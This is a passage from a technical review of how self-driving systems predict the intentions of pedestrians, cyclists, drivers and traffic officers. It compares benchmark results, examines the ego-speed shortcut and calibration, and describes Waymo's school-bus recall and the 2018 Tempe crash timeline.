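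That 0.90 is higher than any score in the table below, but Rahman and colleagues divided the videos differently and halved the frame rate. They report an F1 of 0.86 on JAAD for an older model, PIT, which scores 0.66 in two other 2026 papers. This difference of 0.20 for the same model is much larger than the gaps between the leading models. *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) also uses a recurrent design, with footage from three cameras on Waymo cars, and predicts up to four seconds ahead.

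Skeleton-graph models link joints along the bones, as Waymo's keypoint network did. *GTransPDM* (2024) combines such a graph with a transformer, which uses the attention mechanism described earlier. In *GATEPose*, AlShami, Boult and Kalita (2026) add orientation angles to the skeleton and the box, and report that this significantly improved the predictions. They explain that angles are steadier than joint positions while the car is moving. This is some of the most direct recent evidence that orientation helps. However, they tested on subsets of JAAD and PIE and on two new collections of their own, with 25,000 and 72,000 sequences, so their results aren't directly comparable with the standard ones.

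The best current transformer by the standard protocol is TrajFusionNet+, the September 2026 successor to *TrajFusionNet*. It uses no skeletons:

1. One transformer takes the person's boxes and the car's speed over the window and forecasts both for the next two seconds.
2. Another network looks at the scene in four of the frames, with the past and forecast boxes drawn on top.
3. A third relates the person's position to the nearest road and pavement, the two largest other pedestrians and the two largest vehicles in the image.
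4. The model combines the results into one probability.

All this takes 197 ms on a consumer graphics card, not counting the time to detect and track people.

Wu, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *ESIA*, predict everyone in the scene together. Their software sorts people by whether their heads face left or right and links neighbours who face the same way. It then looks for the set of answers with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each part is −ln(probability):

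total = α × (each person's own evidence) + β × (agreement between linked people) + γ × (fit with the surroundings)

Suppose, ignoring the surroundings, that person A has a 0.4 chance of crossing when judged alone and neighbour B has 0.9, and the network gives a 0.8 chance that both cross, 0.1 that neither does and 0.1 that only one does. The model picks the outcome with the lowest score. With the weights for PIE (α = 2.5, β = 1.6), "both cross" scores 2.9 and "only B crosses" scores 5.2, so the model predicts that A will cross with B. With the weights for JAAD (α = 5.3, β = 0.7), the scores are 5.6 and 4.9, so it predicts that A will not cross. How much a neighbour's behaviour affects the prediction therefore depends on weights that the researchers chose separately for each dataset. In the researchers' examples, the model failed when other traffic hid the person, when the light was dim and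 when people were far away.

The table lists models that followed the standard protocol. PedCMT, a 2024 transformer, receives only boxes and the car's speed.

| Model | PIE, F1 / AUC | JAAD-all, F1 / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "crossing" | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| PedCMT (boxes and speed only) | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.77 |
| *GTransPDM* | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.78 |
| *ESIA* | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.87 |
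| TrajFusionNet+ | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.86 |

On PIE, two seconds or less before the event, a model with no information about the body does as well as models that use skeletons, images and maps of the scene. On JAAD-all, where the speed data are cruder and many more people are irrelevant to the car, models that use images do clearly better.

### Four seconds ahead

A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop comfortably in one to two seconds, but of the 40 crossing-prediction papers that Vinkestijn and You reviewed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and seven reached four seconds. Their own system, GLANCE-LT (November 2026), is an example of the fourth kind of predictor, the vision-language model.

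One method tiles eight video frames into one picture and draws a red box around the pedestrian in each. A written prompt explains that two to four seconds before crossing, pedestrians show signs of planning to cross but not yet of movement. It lists seven cues to check: head and gaze, waiting, movement, crossing place, traffic light, other people and the car's own speed. The model receives the speed as a sentence, for example that the car slowed from 23 to 18 km/h over the past half-second. The researchers adapted the model to dashcam video by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

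They then combined its probability with that of TrEP, a transformer that receives only boxes and speed:

score = β × (TrEP's probability) + (1 − β) × (the vision-language model's probability)

They retrained TrEP and the other published models on windows two to four seconds before the event, and tested everything on the same 16-frame windows from PIE:

| Time before the event | TrEP alone, F1 / AUC | Vision-language model alone, F1 / AUC | Both, F1 / AUC |
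|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.60 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| 2 s | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.89 |
| 3 s | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.89 |
| 4 s | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.84 |

Combining TrEP with the vision-language model gave the best results of the models tested at three and four seconds. At four seconds, the combination was 81% accurate, against 78% for TrEP alone, a difference of about 15 of the 508 test windows. Adding the vision-language model to PVIM, which receives keypoints as well as boxes and speed, did not improve its F1 score of 0.64 at four seconds.

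The vision-language model did worse than TrEP on its own at every range, but it was right about some people whom the other models misjudged. One pedestrian in PIE waited at a crosswalk with their head turned to the road and then didn't cross. Four seconds before the event, all the published models predicted a crossing, while the vision-language model predicted that the person would stay.

Predicting a crossing four seconds ahead may be hard partly because the observation window is only half a second long. The 2023 paper on a model called TAMformer reports an F1 of 0.65 at four seconds, nearly as high as GLANCE-LT's, but TAMformer uses up to 106 frames, or 3.5 seconds, of video. When Vinkestijn and You limited it to 16 frames, the better of two retrained versions reached 0.60. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the longer window may not explain the whole gap.

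The researchers tuned the decision threshold and β on half of the test windows, scored the models on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 such splits. They did this for every model, so the comparison is fair. But tuning the threshold on the test videos raises the absolute scores, and a car arriving in a new city wouldn't have a threshold tuned to that city.

### What happens when a cue is missing

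Vinkestijn and You retrained the vision-language model with each cue left out of the prompt in turn, and again with each cue alone. The table shows the model's F1 scores on the PIE dataset four seconds before the event. F1 was 0.55 with all seven cues and 0.31 with none.

| Cue | All cues except this one | This cue only |
|---|---|---|
| Head and gaze | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Waiting | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Movement | 0.52 | 0.47 |
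| Crossing place | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Traffic light | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Other people | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| The car's own speed | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Removing head and gaze from the prompt made no difference, even though crossers in these recordings turn their heads to the road about twice as often as other people at this range. Removing the car's speed cut the score by almost a third. A prompt that mentioned only speed matched the full prompt at four seconds and had a higher F1 at one, two and three seconds.

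This doesn't show that head direction is useless. Taking "head and gaze" out of the prompt removes only an instruction, and the retrained model can still learn from the head in the pictures, whereas taking out the speed sentence removes a measurement that the model can then only guess from eight small images. The head may also be too small to help, because the system shrinks each frame so much that a head 40 m away covers about one pixel. The researchers name this as a limitation.

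The cues also overlap. Someone waiting at the kerb usually faces the road, so telling the model to check for waiting may lead it to the same people as telling it to check head and gaze. Head and gaze alone raised the F1 score from 0.31 to 0.50, about as much as waiting did.

Small differences in the table mean little because the researchers trained each version once. At one second, for instance, leaving out the crossing place raised the F1 from 0.60 to 0.69. The effect of speed is much more certain, since removing it lowered the F1 by 0.14 to 0.17 at all four ranges.

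### The ego-speed shortcut

Human drivers recorded these videos. When a driver saw someone about to step out, the driver often slowed down, and the recorded speed shows this. A model that receives the speed can therefore predict the crossing by relying on the driver's judgement. In the example sentence from GLANCE-LT's prompt, the speed drops from 23 to 18 km/h in half a second. That is a deceleration of 2.8 m/s², close to the 3.2 m/s² of a comfortable stop, so the driver had already decided to brake.

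A self-driving car has no human driver whose reactions its software can follow. If the software predicts a crossing only after the car slows, and the planner slows the car only after that prediction, the car keeps going. The opposite error is also likely, because the software may raise the probability of crossing for everyone on the pavement when the car slows for a red light or a speed bump.

Other results suggest that the shortcut is widespread. Removing the car's speed from TrajFusionNet+ lowered its F1 on PIE from 0.87 to 0.81 and its recall from 0.88 to 0.76, so it missed twice as many of the people who crossed. On JAAD-all, which has cruder speed labels, its F1 fell only from 0.73 to 0.71. Vinkestijn and You also cite a 2025 study in which general vision-language models depended strongly on the speed given in the text. PedCMT scored high on PIE using only boxes and speed, as one would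 expect if speed reveals many of the answers.

Leaving out the car's speed doesn't completely remove the shortcut. A pedestrian's bounding box grows as the car approaches, and more slowly when the car brakes, so the boxes still contain some information about speed.

A car's speed also affects what pedestrians do, since many cross because the car slows. In a recording, a driver who slows for someone about to cross looks much like a driver whose slowing persuades someone to cross. To separate the two, a model would need the car's planned speed as an input, along with training examples in which cars treated similar pedestrians differently. Neither JAAD nor PIE was designed to provide those.

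### Models that fail in other places

Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven crossing predictors on the PIE dataset and tested them on JAAD, and the other way round. The predictors ranged from networks that look at a single image to ones that combine images, skeletons and bounding boxes. All of them got much worse on the other dataset, though a model that has learned how people prepare to cross should still work when the street changes. Some did worse than random guesses weighted by the share of pedestrians who cross. General video networks, designed to recognise any kind of action, did about as well as networks built for predicting crossings.

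The researchers left out the car's speed because JAAD has no numerical measurement of it, so the ego-speed shortcut can't explain these failures. They point to other differences between the datasets, such as the size of the pedestrians in the image, their position in the scene, the lighting and how much of each person is hidden. The share of pedestrians who cross also differs a great deal.

Vinkestijn and You repeated the test in 2026 with newer models and longer warnings, using speeds that software estimated from JAAD's images. They trained the models only on PIE. The table gives the AUC on JAAD-beh. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

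| Time before the event | TrEP | PVIM | Vision-language model | Vision-language model and TrEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2 s | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 s | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 s | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

TrEP's AUC at four seconds was 0.83 on PIE and 0.47 on JAAD. In one JAAD clip, it predicted at every moment that a person walking through a car park would cross. The use of estimated speeds probably doesn't explain the lower AUC on JAAD, because TrEP did equally well on PIE with estimated and measured speeds.

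The vision-language model kept some ability to rank people by how likely they were to cross, but the evidence is weak. At four seconds, JAAD has only 59 test windows, of which about 20 (34%) show people who crossed. With so few, the margin of error on the model's AUC of 0.63 is roughly ±0.15, a range that includes the 0.5 expected from chance. Its F1 was 0.44, below the 0.51 that a model would get by always answering "crossing". Its results do look more consistent across the four ranges than those of TrEP and PVIM, though the same people probably appear at several of them.

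Vision-language models can also predict crossings poorly. ViCross, a smaller one that other researchers had trained for this task, scored between 0.35 and 0.48 on JAAD with its published parameters. After Vinkestijn and You retrained it to predict crossings further ahead, it predicted a crossing for almost nobody. It was still 70% accurate at four seconds, because 66% of the people in those windows didn't cross.

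Training on both datasets helps only partly. The TrajFusionNet+ paper reports results for six models trained on PIE and JAAD together, without speed, and tested on each. TrajFusionNet+ itself had an F1 of 0.77 on PIE and 0.65 on JAAD-all, compared with 0.87 and 0.73 when it was trained separately for each and given speed. One older model predicted that every person in JAAD would cross. Even this test is easier than driving in a new city, because the models had trained on other videos from both datasets.

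### Can a planner trust the probability?

A planner can slow the car in proportion to the risk only if the scores are well calibrated. Gesnouin and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They grouped predictions by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. A crossing score of 0.2 counts as 80% confidence that the person won't cross. If a model gets 80 of 100 predictions right at 90% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

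Models that rank people about equally well can differ greatly in calibration. To approximate use in varied conditions, the researchers trained each design separately on the three datasets, two of which are versions of JAAD, and averaged the three predictions. On JAAD-all, a network that used only the last image had an AUC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.20, while a video network had an AUC of 0.74 and an error of 0.09. With an error of 0.20, a score of 0.3 could easily mean a real chance of 0.1 or 0.5, which call for very different speeds.

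The video network predicted much better on PIE after training on a large collection of sports videos. Its calibration error was 0.026, compared with 0.205 when it started from random values, and its AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.72. Calibration also improved on the other two datasets, but by less.

Correcting the scores afterwards was less dependable. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number, chosen to fit a set of held-out examples. It gave the lowest average calibration error, 0.042, when the training and test videos came from the same dataset. With the three models averaged, its error was 0.085, the second worst of six methods, evidently because a number tuned on Toronto's streets doesn't fit streets elsewhere. A method that treats the network's last layer as uncertain, and so spreads its predictions, had an average error of 0.042 in the mixed conditions,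 where it did best.

### From dashcam tests to a driverless car

The high scores on PIE probably overstate what the same models could do in a car. The datasets supply bounding boxes that people have checked, so the models never lose track of a pedestrian. The test also starts from a known event, whereas a car has to judge every pedestrian in every frame, including those who will cross in ten seconds and those who will stay standing at a bus stop.

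It also meets far more people who won't cross. On PIE, TrajFusionNet+ catches 88% of crossers, and 86% of the people it flags do cross. With 28% of test samples showing crossers, that implies it wrongly flags about 5.6% of the others. On a street where 5% of people near the road cross, the same rates give this result for 1,000 pedestrians:

- 50 cross, and the model flags 44 of them.
- 950 don't cross, and the model flags 53 of them.
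- Of the 97 people it flags, 45% cross.

The model is no worse on that street, but more than half of its warnings are false. If only 1% of pedestrians cross, about 14% of its warnings are correct.

The poor results on new streets may understate what a robotaxi can do. PIE has six hours of video, while Waymo has trained forecasters on 447,000 hours of driving. Waymo's cars also measure a person's distance directly, while a dashcam model has to infer it from the size of the box drawn around them. A model that learned Toronto's camera angle instead of human behaviour shows the risk of small datasets, but it is weak evidence about a fleet that has driven in many cities.

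More data of the same kind doesn't remove the shortcut, because any company that trains on human driving has recordings in which the driver had already reacted. A convincing test would include every pedestrian in long, unedited drives from a city the model had never seen, and would give the model the car's planned speed instead of the speed a human chose. It would count how often the car braked when nobody was crossing, and how many seconds of warning the car had before each person stepped out.

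## How do cars read cyclists, drivers and people directing traffic?

Pedestrians rarely signal that they are about to cross, but cyclists have arm signals, drivers have indicators, and police officers can direct traffic with legally binding gestures. Most of these signals are also larger than a turn of the head. The table gives their size in a camera image that covers 60°, for a road user 40 m away. It assumes an arm 65 cm long, an indicator lamp 15 cm wide and a front wheel 65 cm across.

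| Cue | 1,920 pixels wide | 5,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian turns their head 20° (movement of the nose) | 1.6 px | 4 px |
| Cyclist holds an arm out, seen from behind (length of the arm) | 30 px | 78 px |
| Driver switches on an indicator (width of the lamp) | 7 px | 18 px |
| Driver turns the front wheels 30°, seen from the side (change in the wheel's width) | 4 px | 10 px |

### Cyclists' arms, heads and lean

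A cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 15 m in three seconds, while a walker covers 4.2 m, so a wrong guess about the cyclist's direction leads to a much larger forecast error. But a bicycle can't move directly sideways, and its rider has to lean to turn. At speed v on a curve of radius r, the angle of lean satisfies tan(lean) = v² / (g × r), where g is 9.8 m/s². At 18 km/h on a 10 m curve, the lean is 14°, which moves the rider's head about 40 cm sideways relative to the wheels. Keypoints on the head and hips would show this lean, while an upright bounding box would only get wider.

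Before moving out around a parked car, a careful cyclist looks over their shoulder, so a car approaching from behind has a view of their face in profile instead of the back of their head. The steering gives another clue, because the handlebars and front wheel can point in a different direction from the frame. *Monocular Visual 8D Pose Estimation for Articulated Bicycles and Cyclists* (2025) estimates the angles of the moving parts as well as the bicycle's position and direction. It suggests predicting whether cyclists will cross a road as a future use.

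Most of the measured results are for arm signals. *Intention Recognition of Pedestrians and Cyclists by 2D Pose Estimation* (2019) introduced a dataset of 219 arm signals filmed with a consumer camera. The signals include two ways of indicating a right turn, so a system has to learn that different poses can mean the same thing.

For *BikeActions*, Buettner, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) put a camera and two lidars on a bicycle and recorded 1.3 hours of daytime traffic in Munich. Software estimated people's 3D skeletons, and annotators cut the recordings into 852 clips of people walking, standing, cycling, or cycling with the left or right arm out. The best of five networks classified 96% of the test clips correctly.

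That figure corresponds to 125 of 130 clips, of which only about 19 would show an arm signal, too few to tell us much about how often a network misses one. Most errors were confusions between two cycling actions or between two pedestrian actions. A network that confuses cycling with signalling has still recognised the cyclist but may forecast the wrong path. The clips were also easier than traffic seen from a car, because they showed people close by, in dry weather, with the whole body visible for at least a second, and each contained a single action.

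Left signals lasted 3.1 seconds on average in these recordings. Cyclists often put the hand back on the handlebars before they turn, so the software has to store the signal until then. If a bus hides the cyclist during the signal, the car may detect only someone riding straight ahead.

Pose can also help predict where a cyclist will cross. *VRU-CIPI* (2025) combines keypoints with information about the scene to predict which way pedestrians and cyclists will cross at intersections. The system is meant to be installed at the intersection, where it could start the crossing signal before people reach the kerb. This is easier than making the same prediction from a moving car, because a fixed camera always films the same street.

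Much less information is available on scooter and wheelchair users. BikeActions has no class for either, and Buettner and colleagues had to drop even running pedestrians and waiting cyclists because they had too few examples. A person on an electric scooter stands almost still while moving at a cyclist's speed, so a network that has learned posture from pedestrians could mistake them for someone waiting. Waymo says that estimating pose helps its cars recognise the movements of someone propelling a wheelchair, instead of relying on recognising the chair. It gives no accuracy figures for wheelchair users or hand signals.

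### Indicators, wheels and creeping forward

Because a car is long and rigid, detectors measure its heading far more accurately than a person's, as the Waymo benchmark results showed. A car also moves along its long axis unless it is skidding.

A car waiting at a junction has the same heading and bounding box whether it will turn left or right, but the angle of its front wheels can show which. A car with a 2.7 m wheelbase and its front wheels turned by 30° will follow a curve of about 4.7 m radius as soon as it moves. *SILM* (2025) gives a forecaster nine keypoints for each vehicle, including its corners and wheels, alongside its track. For bicycles and motorcycles, the nine points include the handlebars, seat, pedals and wheels.

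Creeping forward is a sign that the driver wants to go, and a tracker can detect it without any of these details. But at 0.3 m/s, a car moves only 15 cm in half a second, and the tracker has to distinguish that from jitter in the bounding box.

Lane position matters more on faster roads. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) predicts whether a driver will keep the lane, move left or move right within a set time, taking into account up to eight surrounding vehicles. It defines "intention" by whether the lane change happens, so it predicts an action in the sense used earlier.

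The method uses recursive Bayesian filtering, which updates the probability of each outcome with every new frame. In a simplified example, 5% of drivers are about to move left, and in any frame they are twice as likely as other drivers to be drifting towards the line. If a driver keeps drifting, the probability that they are about to move left rises to 10% after one frame, 17% after two, 30% after three and 46% after four. Drivers who are only wandering within their lane also drift for several frames in a row, so treating every frame as independent evidence would make the estimate rise too fast.

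An indicator can warn of a manoeuvre before the car moves. *DeepSignals* (2019), which trained a network to detect indicators and hazard lights in video, calls such signals unambiguous. But drivers forget to switch them on or off, so a planner should probably treat a flashing indicator as strong but not conclusive evidence of what the driver will do.

Detecting a turn signal takes time as well as enough image resolution. Indicators flash once or twice a second and are dark for about half of each cycle, so one image can easily miss them. Watching a full cycle takes between half a second and a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 to 14 m. The car also has to see both sides of the other vehicle, because a left indicator looks the same as hazard lights if a parked van hides the right-hand lamps.

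For these reasons, systems usually locate the lamps first and then analyse how they change. *TLD* (2024) is a dataset of 152,690 images with separate labels for brake lights and turn signals. It comes with a method that tracks each vehicle and then classifies its lights over several frames. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) points out that lamp positions can also help show which way a car is facing, because cars are symmetrical.

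Tests for vision-language models have begun to include vehicle lights. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers them in a task on the visible state of other vehicles. *Descriptor* (2025), which introduces the DTPQA test, places a simulated truck at different distances and asks which indicator is on. DTPQA uses the image of each scene in which the lamp is brightest, chosen from several. The test therefore measures how far away a model can see a lit lamp, and a model could do well on it but still miss a real indicator during the half-second when the lamp is off.

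### Recognising a gesture

Lee and colleagues found that explicit gestures are rare in ordinary traffic, but gestures may become more common around driverless cars. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians gestured in 70% of their encounters with automated vehicles, though people may gesture more in an experiment than on a street.

Mahdi and colleagues built a recogniser that shows how gestures can be read from keypoints:

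1. A pose estimator marks 17 keypoints in every frame of a video.
2. The software measures each keypoint's position from the middle of the hips and divides it by the size of the torso. A nearby person and a distant one then give similar numbers.
3. It condenses the clip into 76 numbers. Most are average and maximum positions of the keypoints, and the rest include the distance between the hands and how fast they move.
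4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, chooses between "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture".

The recogniser was 83% accurate using only positions and distances, 67% using only movement, and 87% using both. It was less accurate on "stop", at 71% even with both kinds of information. The percentages fit a test set of 54 clips, 17 of which showed "stop", so the recogniser got five of those wrong. Some were probably confused with greetings, because a raised hand can mean either. Others contained the repeated arm movements typical of "go". If a car took "stop" for "thank you", it might drive on towards the person trying to stop it.

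The speed of the left hand was the highest-ranked feature, but it may not work everywhere. The researchers attribute its ranking to pedestrians on the right side of the road using their left hands to signal to vehicles. Pedestrians on the other side would presumably use their right hands more, so the recogniser may partly have learned where the pedestrians were standing.

Traffic officers use a fixed set of gestures, which should be easier to learn, but the recordings are mostly staged. For *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020) recorded several actors as 250 sequences of 3D skeletons, each 16 to 90 seconds long. Their networks had to classify the gesture at every time step, as a car would, instead of receiving a clip already trimmed to the gesture.

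*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, describes another dataset, TPGR, as the only known public one, although Wiederer and colleagues had also released theirs. TPGR contains 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese police gestures, some of them indoors. Its labels start some time after each gesture begins, to give a network more frames to work with. According to the survey, this trains networks to respond late, which would add to the processing delays described earlier.

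Published systems recognize police gestures with around 90% accuracy. *Fast Real-Time Pipeline for Robust Arm Gesture Recognition* (2025) lists results between 87.7% and 93.3% from three earlier systems, each tested on different data. According to the paper, many such systems don't handle changes in viewing angle or gesture speed. On a street, an officer may stand side-on to the car, with one arm hidden behind the body.

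Vision-language models could in principle recognise gestures without training on a fixed list. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) had leading models describe and classify gestures by pedestrians and people directing traffic. None was accurate enough to trust. The tests date from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

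### Who the gesture is for

A person who raises a hand at the kerb may want the car to stop, or may be thanking the driver behind it, greeting a friend across the road or hailing a taxi. Even if the car recognised every gesture correctly, it would still have to work out what the person meant.

The direction of a person's body helps show which car a wave is meant for, but often not precisely enough. For someone 10 m away, two cars side by side in lanes 3.5 m apart are separated by an angle of 19°. The angle falls to 10° at 20 m and 5° at 40 m. The body-orientation network described earlier was off by 14° on average on unfamiliar street images, so beyond about 15 m a car using it couldn't reliably tell from the person's chest which lane the wave was meant for. Head direction would help if the software could measure it more precisely.

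Few datasets train a system to judge whether a gesture is meant for it. Mahdi and colleagues used only front-view videos, so nearly every gesture was presumably aimed at the camera. Their recogniser could learn what a wave meant without learning to ignore waves meant for someone else.

Context can show which car a wave is meant for when the angle doesn't. A wave is more likely to be for the first car in a queue than for the third, and more likely to be for a car that has just slowed down than for one going the other way. If the neighbouring car drives off right after the wave, its driver probably thought it was for them.

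The meaning of a traffic officer's signal depends on where the driver is relative to the officer. In many countries, an officer who holds both arms out sideways stops the traffic in front of and behind them, while traffic from the sides may go. If the car's estimate of which way the officer is facing is off by 180°, it still gets the right instruction, but if the estimate is off by 90°, it gets the opposite one.

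Stopping for a "stop" meant for someone else usually delays the car by a few seconds, whereas obeying a "go" meant for someone else could take it into crossing traffic. A sensible planner would therefore slow for almost anyone who seems to want it to stop, but would move on a pedestrian's "go" only if the road was clear anyway. An officer waving traffic through a red light is harder to handle, because the car has to recognise the person's authority, the gesture and whom it is meant for before it breaks an ordinary rule.

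### School buses

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights has a fixed legal meaning and is addressed to everyone. Education Week (2026) reports that every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for such a bus on a two-lane road without a median. The car has to recognise the signal and stop until it ends, but it doesn't have to judge whether a child is about to cross.

Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for school buses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

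On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 of its driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again too early. Waymo gives two causes that acted together:

- The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
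- A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved.

By this account, the recalled fault was in prediction and planning. The cars had reacted to the buses, but then an estimate of what another vehicle would do overrode a signal that required no such estimate. Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November so that its cars prioritize staying stopped for school buses. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

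The incidents continued. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, refers in an email of 24 November to 19 cases documented by the Austin school district. The trade publication School Bus Fleet quotes the district as saying that five of them happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the fix. Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until 17 November, so those five cases don't show that the update failed.

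A case on 12 January 2026 is harder to explain that way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

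The remote worker made the immediate error. The question suggests that the software wasn't certain about the bus's signals, but the software may send such questions routinely. The preliminary account gives no probable cause, so it doesn't establish that perception failed.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, Education Week reports. Austin recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But there are far more human drivers, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters.

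On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. NHTSA says most of the incidents reported in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

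NHTSA hasn't said what caused the later incidents, and its query is partly meant to find out. The software may still have moved the cars off because of another vehicle, remote workers may have given more wrong answers, or the cars may have misread the buses' lights and stop arms. NHTSA had already raised the last possibility in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), where it asked Waymo how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses and what part remote workers play.

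## How much do mistakes about intent matter on the road?

A planner has to choose a speed even when the forecast for the person at the kerb is vague or wrong. A wrong forecast leads to a collision only if the car is going too fast to recover.

### When a small chance is enough to slow down

One simple rule compares expected costs. If p is the probability that the person will cross, the car should slow down when:

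p × (cost of a collision) > (cost of slowing)

The threshold for p is therefore the harm of slowing divided by the harm of a collision. If, for illustration, hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for no reason, the threshold is 0.1%. A person with a 1% chance of crossing is at ten times that threshold, even though 99 of every 100 such people will stay on the pavement.

The threshold also depends on how the car slows. Easing off delays the passengers briefly, while an emergency stop can throw them forward and surprise the driver behind. If an emergency stop is 20 times as bad as easing off, it is worth making only when p is above 2%. A car that follows the rule will therefore ease off for many people but brake hard for only a few.

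Taken literally, the rule would still slow the car for almost everyone. On a street where 5% of the people near the road cross, nearly everyone near the road has more than a 0.1% chance of crossing. But most people who cross wait for a gap, or stop if the car keeps coming. The planner needs the probability of a collision if the car doesn't slow, which is the chance that the person crosses in front of the car multiplied by the chance that they misjudge or fail to notice it.

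A head turned to the road can raise the chance that a pedestrian crosses while lowering the chance of a collision. On the street where the chance of crossing was 5%, it rose to about 9% for a head turned to the road and fell to about 2% for a head turned elsewhere. Suppose, using invented ratios, that 1 in 200 crossers who have looked misjudge the car, and that 1 in 10 who haven't looked walk out in front of it. The chance of a collision is then 0.045% for the person who looked and 0.2% for the person who didn't. A planner that used only the crossing probabilities could slow for the person who looked, even though the other is more likely to be hit.

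Few models are accurate enough for thresholds this low. Even the well-calibrated video network described earlier was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, 26 times the 0.1% threshold. A low score from such a model isn't enough to justify passing someone at full speed.

### Plans that keep a stop possible

A planner doesn't have to decide at once whether the person will cross. It can make a contingency plan, which starts with one action and then branches depending on what the person does. For example, the car might slow a little now, then either speed up again or stop. The planner checks that the car will still be able to stop when the plan branches.

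Suppose a car doing 50 km/h is 40 m from the person at the kerb, takes 0.5 s to respond and can brake at 7 m/s²:

- If it keeps its speed, it needs 21 m to stop, so it can watch for 1.4 s before it has to decide.
- If it slows gently to 40 km/h, at 2 m/s², it needs only 14 m to stop and can watch for 2.1 s.

If the person stays put and the car speeds up again, easing off has added about 0.7 s to the trip. It has also given the car 0.7 s more to watch the person, which is longer than the half-second of video that most crossing models need.

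### Slowing for people the car can't see

The software can't forecast the movement of someone it hasn't detected. A cautious planner instead assumes that a person might be standing in any hidden place beside the road, and chooses a speed that lets the car stop within the distance it can see. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at, where d is the length of clear view. With the same delay and braking as before:

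| Clear view | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 14 km/h |
| 5 m | 20 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h |

In the earlier example of a person waiting behind a parked van, the car had a clear view from only 5 m away, so it would have to pass the van at 20 km/h.

Applying this rule everywhere would make the car too cautious. On a street lined with parked cars, someone could step out of any gap, so a car that always assumed the worst would crawl the whole way. In the extreme case, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem, every possible path looks too risky and the machine stops moving. Slowing for everyone would also prompt more people to cross. The planner therefore has to weigh the risk from hidden people by how likely they are to be there, and they are much more likely to be outside a school at drop-off time than beside a warehouse at midnight.

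### Tempe, 2018: visible for 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

The table condenses the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which reconstructs what the software calculated in the seconds before the crash.

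| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the lane to the car's left |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
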